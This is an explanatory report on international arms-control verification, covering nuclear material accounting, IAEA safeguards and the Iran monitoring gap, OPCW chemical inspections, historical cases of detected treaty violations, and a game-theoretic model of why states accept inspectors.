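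Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fuel workshop starts the year with 200 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg. According to its records, 205 kg should be left, but the operator measures 203.5 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, error alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the workshop would not be accused of diverting material. An alarm set at 1.65 kg would go off falsely in 5 per cent of years. It would catch a theft of 3.3 kg about 95 per cent of the time and would be virtually certain to catch a loss of 25 kg.

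The same method barely works at a very large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. With the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 6 per cent. The chance exceeds 95 per cent only for thefts above about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Operators can help by closing their books more often, but the agency also has to watch the material as it moves.

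An operator could also falsify records so that they balance, so inspectors take their own measurements. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg could empty eight cans and fill them with something else. Inspectors who choose 50 cans at random and check each with a radiation detector have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the eight. The state could instead take 40 grams from every can. A quick detector reading might miss a 4 per cent loss, so inspectors weigh some cans precisely and send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna.

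### Seals and cameras

Measuring every can of nuclear material again each month would be expensive and would disrupt the facility. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguards agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly provide for seals and cameras. Inspectors can seal the cans after measuring them, then check the seals at the next visit and re-measure only a few cans. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

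Cameras work well where removing material takes heavy equipment. Spent fuel from a power reactor sits under several metres of water, and it is so radioactive that a thief would need a crane and a shielded cask weighing many tonnes. A camera that takes a picture every few minutes has a good chance of recording the removal. It sits in a tamper-indicating housing and digitally signs its images, so the operator can't substitute old ones. Inspectors then check the images for movements that don't match the operator's records.

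At some facilities the instruments also transmit data to the agency, including images, radiation readings, and a record of when anyone opened or closed an electronic seal. Inspectors then don't have to travel just to collect recordings. The agency also learns quickly when a camera has failed. Otherwise it might not find out until the next visit, when months of images could be missing.

When an instrument raises an alarm, people still have to find out why. If a camera stops recording for a month and no second instrument covers the gap, nobody in Vienna can reconstruct what happened in the room, so inspectors have to go back and measure the material again.

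The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records a visit to Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June as part of the agency's regular quarterly checks there. According to a Persian version of the agency's November report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, inspectors prepared in October to verify the plant's spent fuel before Iran moves it to a new dry store, probably in 2027. They need to verify it before the move because fuel in a closed cask is hard to measure.

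### Looking beyond declared sites

From the beginning, some people saw the weakness of inspecting only what a state declares. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American report of March 1946 quoted by Mayhew and colleagues, warned that inspection would "not be an adequate safeguard" if governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy as they chose. The report led to an American proposal for international control, but the United Nations commission that debated it reached no agreement. States eventually built a system that left nuclear industries under national control and added inspectors.

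Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Hiding any of it therefore violates the treaty, but the agency's routine inspections could cover only agreed points in declared facilities. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had wanted to limit the burden of inspection and protect commercial secrets. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but rarely did. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large hidden programme in Iraq, the agency's members agreed on the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

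A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Analysts can use this information to check whether the whole programme makes sense. For example, a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant would need to explain why.

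The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they don't routinely inspect. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a nuclear site they are already visiting. They don't have to accuse the state of anything, but they can't go wherever they like in the country.

Inspectors may also take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Handling uranium releases particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which settle in cracks and are very hard to clean away. A laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a single particle and so tell natural uranium from enriched. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three sites that Iran had not declared (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad), and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three.

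In practice, access can take much longer than 24 hours. The agency asked to visit two of those locations in January 2020. Crisis Group reports that Iran agreed only on 26 August, and that inspectors then sampled one location and scheduled a visit to the other for September. The particles survived the delay, but equipment or documents might not have.

By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). After a protocol takes effect, the agency still needs years to establish that a state has no hidden nuclear material, even with the state's help. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could confirm this only for declared material. The EU (2026) also reported 75 and said that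 the agency was still evaluating 63 states.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, concluded with six powers in 2015, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to accept further checks. Inspectors could request daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz for 15 years. Instruments on the pipes there continuously measured how enriched the uranium gas was, so the agency didn't have to wait for laboratory results.

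The agreement also extended monitoring to materials and parts that ordinary safeguards barely cover. The agency could monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge workshop, and each would have given the agency another chance to detect the effort.

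If Iran objected to an agency visit to an undeclared site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle it, a joint commission then had seven days to decide by majority, and Iran had three days to comply. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to remove evidence. That concern is fair for a computer or a box of components, but weaker for uranium particles.

Iran also stood to gain from early inspections, because under Security Council resolution 2231, reproduced in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the earlier UN resolutions against it ended only when the council received an IAEA report on Iran's initial steps. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the protocol and checking the agreement cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions. This is a lot for one country, since the agency's whole safeguards budget is about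 €160 million, but far less than a war would cost.

After the United States left the agreement, Iran reduced its cooperation in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. An inspectorate can make it very hard to tamper with a camera secretly, but it cannot stop a government from openly removing it.

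### What the agency can see in Iran now

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them terminated in November. Inspectors returned to facilities that had not been struck, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency's later reports record inspections only at Bushehr.

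Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including three units at Bushehr. The table compares the agency's last firm information with what it can establish now.

| Subject | Last firm information | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Regular inspections, including in September and October 2026 | Inspectors can verify it |
| Enriched uranium | Estimated at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Size, composition and location unknown |
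| Centrifuges | Workshop access until February 2021 | Numbers unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Exact location unknown; never inspected |
| Tunnels at Isfahan | Store for uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent | Satellites saw regular vehicle traffic in early 2026; contents unverified |
| Khondab heavy-water plant | Satellite images of severe damage in March 2026 | No check on the ground |

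The most worrying gap is the uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency would normally want to check such material about once a month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports a complaint by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that the agency has had no continuity of knowledge about the stock for a year and a half.

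Satellites are a poor substitute for inspection because the material is compact. Images could show the damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and vehicles outside the Isfahan tunnels, but not what was in the vehicles. Iran may have moved some equipment or material before the strikes ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the attacks began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material, and said it would explain them later.

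Inspectors planned to visit the enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing of Iran started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's return in 2021 to an older declaration rule contributed to the problem. Under that rule, a state provides design information about 180 days before a plant is due to receive nuclear material. The current rule, which the IAEA considers binding on Iran, requires the information as soon as a state decides to build. Earlier notice would have given inspectors a better chance to visit before the war.

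None of this shows that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but the agency can't rule it out. The longer the gap lasts, the harder it will be to close. If inspectors find 400 kg, they will have to decide whether the missing 40 kg leaked from a bombed cylinder, lies under rubble, or went somewhere else. The balance equation would show the same 40 kg shortfall in each case.

The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has proposed revisiting the Cairo procedures, and his November report encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told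 the agency's board in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he also holds that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

### Chemical weapons and chemical factories

One of the OPCW's two jobs was to watch states destroy their declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes of poison. Inspectors checked the declared stocks and put seals on the bunkers. While a destruction plant was running, they stayed there around the clock, compared each batch with the inventory, and used cameras and the plant's own process data to follow it to the furnace or reactor. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

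The other job, monitoring the chemical industry, has no end date. Many ordinary chemicals can serve as ingredients for weapons, so the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and a few closely related chemicals, all of which have hardly any other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are common in industry. Companies report what they make to their governments, which report to the OPCW. Governments must also declare many other plants that make organic chemicals, because the equipment there could be suitable for making weapons.

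Before the pandemic the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year, equal to roughly 5 per cent of the about 5,000 plants open to inspection worldwide. Inspectors visit the few Schedule 1 facilities often and most of the others rarely. The convention caps visits to Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants in any one country at 20 a year, so in a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors can visit at most 2 per cent of them each year.

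At a typical plant, inspectors tour the production area, compare the records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A company can protect its recipes through managed access, for example by letting inspectors test a sample for banned substances on the spot with software that reports only matches with a list of relevant chemicals. The staff work for the OPCW, not their governments, and the organisation restricts who may see the raw data, as the Arms Control Association points out.

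The OPCW's budget was €80–90 million a year in the mid-2020s, about half what the IAEA spends on safeguards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors and loses experienced staff because of a seven-year limit on employment.

### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its 41 members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must then allow access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival, or five days in total with the minimum notice. Meanwhile inspectors can watch the exits. If the site is sensitive, the host may let them choose a certain number of rooms at random to inspect instead of giving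 access to every room.

No state has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, and the reason isn't a lack of suspicion. In 2003 the United States accused Iran of having a chemical weapons programme, and it later declared Russia and Syria in breach of the convention.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states don't demand these inspections when a great power protects the violator. This fits Syria, which had Russian support for most of its war. Russia couldn't have blocked an inspection alone, because it had one vote on the council and would have needed 30 more. Its support must have deterred requests through the political consequences states expected, or through doubt that Syria would let the inspectors do their job.

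Another possible reason is that the accusing state fears inspectors would find nothing. Five days is enough to drive shells away from a warehouse, although traces in production equipment would be harder to remove. If the inspectors then reported finding no weapons, the accused state could present the report as proof of innocence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look.

States have found other ways to get evidence. After Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to its territory to confirm the identity of the nerve agent. The visit did not need Russian consent and was almost certain to find something, but it could not show where the poison came from. A challenge inspection in Russia might have helped to show that if Britain had known which building to inspect.

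The best evidence about why chemical challenge inspections go unused comes from the IAEA. Its inspectors make more than 100 complementary access visits a year, often at shorter notice than a chemical challenge allows, so states evidently can tolerate sudden visits to unusual places. An international official decides on these visits, whereas a challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another. That suggests the public accusation is a bigger obstacle than the intrusion, although the comparison is imperfect because complementary access mostly takes place in countries that nobody seriously suspects.

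An unused right may still deter some cheating, but probably less as time passes. After nearly 30 years, the first request would be a major diplomatic event, which gives states another reason not to make it.

### Why permanent bodies use more instruments

International inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues connect this with investment in lasting infrastructure, such as the IAEA's cameras and the test-ban network. A permanent body can spread the cost of designing and certifying one camera over hundreds of sites in dozens of countries. It also has technicians, a secure place to send the data, and analysts who will still be there in ten years. Two states with a treaty that may expire have less reason to build all this.

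The host's willingness to accept monitoring matters at least as much. A government may accept an IAEA camera in a fuel store because the pictures go to an organisation it belongs to, under confidentiality rules it helped to write. It would be much less willing to let a military rival install electronics next to its missiles. What each body inspects also matters, because a fixed camera can watch spent fuel that sits in the same pool for years but can't follow a mobile missile.

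The ratio of 8.7 is uncertain because it rests on small numbers. Only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms belong to international bodies. The ratio would be 8.7 if, for example, seven of those 21 and three of the other 78 involved remote monitoring, and reclassifying two or three mechanisms could then change it a great deal. The comparison may also understate how much states rely on remote methods, because they can use satellite surveillance without any inspection mechanism that a database would record.

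## Which methods have caught violations?

Satellites, intelligence services and informants gave the first sign of most of the known violations at secret sites. Inspectors have done better at catching states that lied about sites and materials they had declared. The table compares eight cases, using dates that governments or inspectors have made public. Intelligence services may have known of some cases earlier.

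| Case | What the state hid | What first revealed it | How long that took | What people on site added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | A large radar in a forbidden place | Satellite photographs, 1983 | About 4 years from the start of construction | Evidence about its purpose |
| Soviet biological weapons | A programme run partly through civilian institutes | An anthrax outbreak in 1979, then a defector in 1989 | 4 years after the ban took effect for the first clue, 14 for the full scale | Suspicious equipment, but no admission |
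| Iraq's nuclear programme | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Searches and a defector after the 1991 war | About 9 years | Most of what is now known |
| North Korea's plutonium | Extra rounds of plutonium separation | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | About 3 years, but only months after inspections began | The discovery itself |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | An enrichment plant, and centrifuge tests elsewhere | An exile group, 2002 | About 2 years from the start of construction | Proof of the secret tests |
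| Iran's plant at Fordow | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | Western intelligence, made public in 2009 | At least 2 years | Confirmation of its design and progress |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | A ground-launched missile of forbidden range | Intelligence on flight tests, by 2011 | About 3 years from the first test | Nothing, as inspections had ended in 2001 |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Chemicals and sites missing from its declaration | Inspectors' checks from 2014 | Less than a year after the declaration | The discovery itself |

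### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

An American satellite did not detect the ten-storey Krasnoyarsk radar until July 1983, after several years of construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Once the satellite had photographed the radar, the violation was clear, because the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep inside Siberia.

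Three members of the US Congress visited the Soviet radar site in September 1987 with aides and two scientists. They spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found no sign that the builders had strengthened the walls against a nuclear blast. They concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to serve in a missile defence and did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

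The visitors were wrong about the violation, because compliance depended on where the radar stood and which way it faced. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had already conceded this in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published. The visitors were closer to the truth about the radar's purpose. In September 1989 Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar, as Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) recounts. The Soviet Union had put it at Krasnoyarsk because building at a permitted site in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive.

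### A missile that looked legal in each test

Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011 but did not formally accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty until 2014. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that the delay arose either because American analysts had disagreed about the missile or because its early flights had stayed below 500 kilometres, where the treaty's ban began.

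The American government later gave a different account in a 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*. Coats said Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile.

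Inspectors would probably not have helped much, even if the INF inspections had continued past 2001. They had the right to visit declared and former missile sites, but the 9M729 was a new missile. Its range was also hard to judge on the ground. When Russia displayed a 9M729 canister in January 2019 and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, the United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not prove the missile's range.

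### Missed in Iraq, found in North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the fuel for its research reactors. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not routinely enter. It also built a larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which used huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and few analysts were looking for it. American aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the Gulf War, apparently without knowing what it was.

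After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. A defector told American officials about the magnets, and satellite images helped the inspectors follow the equipment as Iraq moved it. On 28 June 1991 they photographed it on trucks leaving a base at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and documents that the inspectors seized in September described its work on a bomb. The same inspectorate had missed the programme for about nine years, but it uncovered most of it in a few months once it had intelligence and could inspect wherever it chose.

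North Korea is the clearest case of routine inspectors making the discovery themselves. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories, which could date the work. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and chemical separation removes any americium already there. The time since separation is therefore

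$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{N_{Am}}{N_{Pu}}\right)$$

where $N_{Am}$ and $N_{Pu}$ are the numbers of atoms of americium-241 and plutonium-241 in the sample, and λ, the decay rate, is about 0.0485 a year. A ratio of 5 per cent means that North Korea separated the plutonium about a year earlier, and 16 per cent means about three years. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

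The samples showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images showed two buildings that seemed to hold undeclared waste from the process, and testing that waste might have revealed the amount. The IAEA asked to inspect the buildings in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Natanz and Fordow

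The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, publicly identified the site at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with centrifuges already running.

The plant the exiles had exposed was not clearly a violation, because the older declaration rule still applied and let Iran describe a plant after starting to build it. The clearer breach was at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium without telling the agency. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples there in August 2003. The inspectors still found enriched uranium particles, and Iran admitted the tests in October.

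American, British and French intelligence services had been following Iran's work on an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, for some time before Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. American officials believed Iran had realised they knew. The three governments announced the discovery four days later. In October, inspectors found the plant still under construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. Iran said it had started the project in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier work at the site, so the inspectors could not fully establish its history.

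### Defectors and the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. Vaccines and weapons need much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs of an institute could not show which it made. The first strong clue was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists accepted this explanation.

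Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme's scale. American and British experts visited several institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including chambers for testing explosive devices, but their hosts denied any weapons work. One of the hosts, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and later described how the staff had prepared the sites to mislead the visitors.

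Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to use visits to resolve the remaining doubts, according to the Arms Control Association. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The inspectors could neither confirm nor refute the suspicion without an insider to explain what they were seeing.

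### The gaps in Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which it destroyed or handed over for destruction. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether the declaration was complete.

The team compared Syria's statements with documents, interviews and samples, and kept finding discrepancies. Some samples from places where Syria had declared no nerve-agent work contained traces of nerve agents or their by-products. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

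The team quickly established that the declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't find out how much Syria had kept. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which international investigators attributed to the government, left little doubt that Syria had kept some. Inspectors could visit undeclared places freely only after the new government invited them in 2025, and by then some sites had been looted or bombed.

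### A false alarm at Kumchang-ri

Inspectors can also show that a suspicion is wrong. *Kumjangni Fact or Fiction* (Quinones, 1998) quotes a New York Times report of 17 August 1998 that satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain. American analysts thought the workers were building a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which would have broken the 1994 agreement freezing North Korea's plutonium programme.

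The evidence was suggestive. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had shown tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, the military crew that built Yongbyon was doing the work, and there were dams that could have supplied cooling water. North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It settled for food aid, and NTI values what it received after the visit at about $300 million. The American government insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian.

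A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999, measuring and filming all the underground areas of the main complex. The US government's report on the visit, published in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* explains that the tunnels were also the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. This was stronger evidence than empty rooms alone would have been, because North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months since the newspaper report but could hardly have rebuilt the whole complex to look innocent.

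The report concluded only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present", because North Korea could still adapt the site with substantial changes. A second American team found the tunnels empty and unchanged in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Around the same time, the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was helping North Korea with uranium enrichment. The visits ruled out a reactor in one mountain but provided no information about centrifuges elsewhere.

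Informants raise false alarms too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" convinced American officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist. NTI also records a North Korean defector's claim that Kumchang-ri ventilated fumes from a uranium plant about 30 kilometres away, which seems implausible given the distance.

### Do outsiders find and inspectors confirm?

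In cases such as Fordow and Kumchang-ri, remote monitoring or informants pointed to suspected sites, and inspectors only confirmed or refuted the suspicions. Baker also judges that the IAEA can't do without tips from national intelligence agencies when it looks for undeclared facilities, but he adds that the agency's own investigations can give those tips an international credibility that a single government's secret evidence lacks.

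North Korea and Syria are exceptions, because inspectors discovered the violations there. Kalaye Electric is a partial exception, because outsiders pointed to the workshop but samples proved what Iran had done there. In all three cases, unlike the others, inspectors could take samples and compare the results with what the state had told them. This comparison can show that a declaration is false, and so reveal a violation that no satellite has detected.

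Visits did not always establish whether a violation had occurred. Visitors to Krasnoyarsk reached the wrong verdict, and visits to Soviet biological institutes ended with the hosts denying any violation. Visits worked best when visitors could measure something that would distinguish compliance from a violation, such as the shape of a tunnel or the age of plutonium.

### Why the record is a poor test

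The table leaves out undiscovered violations. Baker thinks there are probably few secret nuclear weapons programmes, since a state that wants prestige or deterrence has to tell others about its weapons, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. This argument is reasonable for completed nuclear arsenals but less convincing for biological weapons, or for any programme that a state abandoned and never admitted to.

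Deterrence also makes the record misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states want to cheat, and that inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the cheating at declared sites while intelligence services would find half of any secret sites. Knowing this, 18 states build secret sites and two cheat at declared ones. Intelligence services then find nine violations and inspectors find about two. Inspectors look much less useful in this record, although they are the better detectors and have forced most of the cheats into a slower and more expensive method.

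There is some evidence that inspections deter violations. The Arms Control Association says that Iraq apparently held back from some weapons work after 1991 for fear that inspectors would catch it. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and finds no attempt to take a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full safeguards. Iraq came closest when, after invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

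States that have accepted inspectors are also an unusual group. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the visits would reveal few other secrets. Inspectors may have found little under those treaties partly because relations had already improved. In contrast, inspectors were bound to find more in Iraq and Syria, which accepted unusually intrusive inspections after a military defeat or under threat of attack.

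Even the good results rest on very few cases. Baker reports no known major failure for the INF, START and New START systems, for the test-ban network, or for IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol. But he also finds at most a few known attempts at serious violation under each kind of system. Catching two attempts out of two would be weak evidence, because a system that catches only half of all violations would do the same a quarter of the time.

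### Years between detection and response

Governments often knew about a violation for years before they did much about it. The Arms Control Association warns against blaming inspectors when they report a problem and nobody acts.

The United States declared the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation in 1984. In July 1988 Ronald Reagan's advisers were still split over whether to call it a "material breach", which would have given the United States grounds to suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. Colin Powell told Reagan in a memorandum, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty and that the government had no specific military response in mind. Some advisers feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 January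 1989, two days before he left office, that there was no time left to make the change.

The United States refused to conclude a new strategic weapons treaty until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, and that seems to have worked. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty and eventually agreed to tear the radar down. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation that October, more than six years after the first satellite photograph of the radar.

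The response to the 9M729 took even longer and ended worse. The United States first raised the missile with Russia in 2013. The two sides made no progress when the treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016, and Russia later deployed several battalions of the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, almost eight years after Congress first heard about the problem. Leaving allowed the United States to build missiles the treaty had banned, but it also removed the legal limit on Russia's.

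Secrecy probably slowed the response to Russia's INF violation. The 2014 American compliance report did not identify the missile or the evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2014), and the United States did not publish the missile's designation until late 2017. Inspectors' findings are easier to show to other governments. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, less than a year after its first inspection there. But public findings don't guarantee a quick response. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, seven years after inspectors began questioning its declaration.

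## Why do states so seldom admit inspectors?

States seldom admit inspectors mainly because an inspection that proves compliance can also show a rival how to attack, undermine or outbuild them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. They examine three arms contests that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries: the contest over Iraq's weapons, the one among the great powers between the world wars, and the one between the Cold War superpowers. These cases are important because of their size, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

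### When does a deal need access?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If B accepts, it then decides whether to work secretly on a new weapon. Under a deal, A makes more generous offers as long as it doesn't catch B arming.

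A "closed" deal is one in which A can only watch from outside. As with the battleship treaties, it holds if B expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

The symbols mean the same as for battleships: δ discounts the future, λ is the chance that B's secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects the work if it hasn't succeeded, *S* is the saving from a deal, and *k* is the cost of trying. B's gain from cheating is now *W* − *V*, where *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon and *V* is what it can expect if A catches and punishes it first.

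B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, which makes the deal "open", but an open deal has to meet two conditions. The inequality above must still hold after recalculating *S* and *V*, because what the inspectors learn may improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. There must also be enough value in the deal to keep both sides from abandoning it:

$$W_A + \lambda W + (1-\lambda)V_0 - \frac{k}{\delta} \;\le\; T$$

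*T* is the total value of everything in dispute. $W_A$ is what A could get by using the inspectors' knowledge in a conflict, and $V_0$ is what B can expect without a deal. The terms after $W_A$ add up to what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and trying to arm.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 10, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1. A conflict before B has the weapon is worth 5.5 to A and 3 to B, while a conflict afterwards is worth 7.5 to B. With these values A would rather fight than let B arm, so without a deal A gets 5.5 and B gets 3. Together they get 8.5 of the original 10, so *S*, the amount conflict destroys, is 1.5.

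The right side of the first inequality is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7.5 − 3), or 0.71. The left side reaches 0.71 when τ is about 0.41. If A's satellites would detect B's work only 30 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.59, so B would cheat and a deal would need inspectors.

Suppose that access which raises τ above 0.3 also raises A's conflict value by 0.5(τ − 0.3), while B's stays at 3. A deal then works only when τ is at least about 0.44, up from 0.41, because A has a better alternative to the deal and can offer B less for complying.

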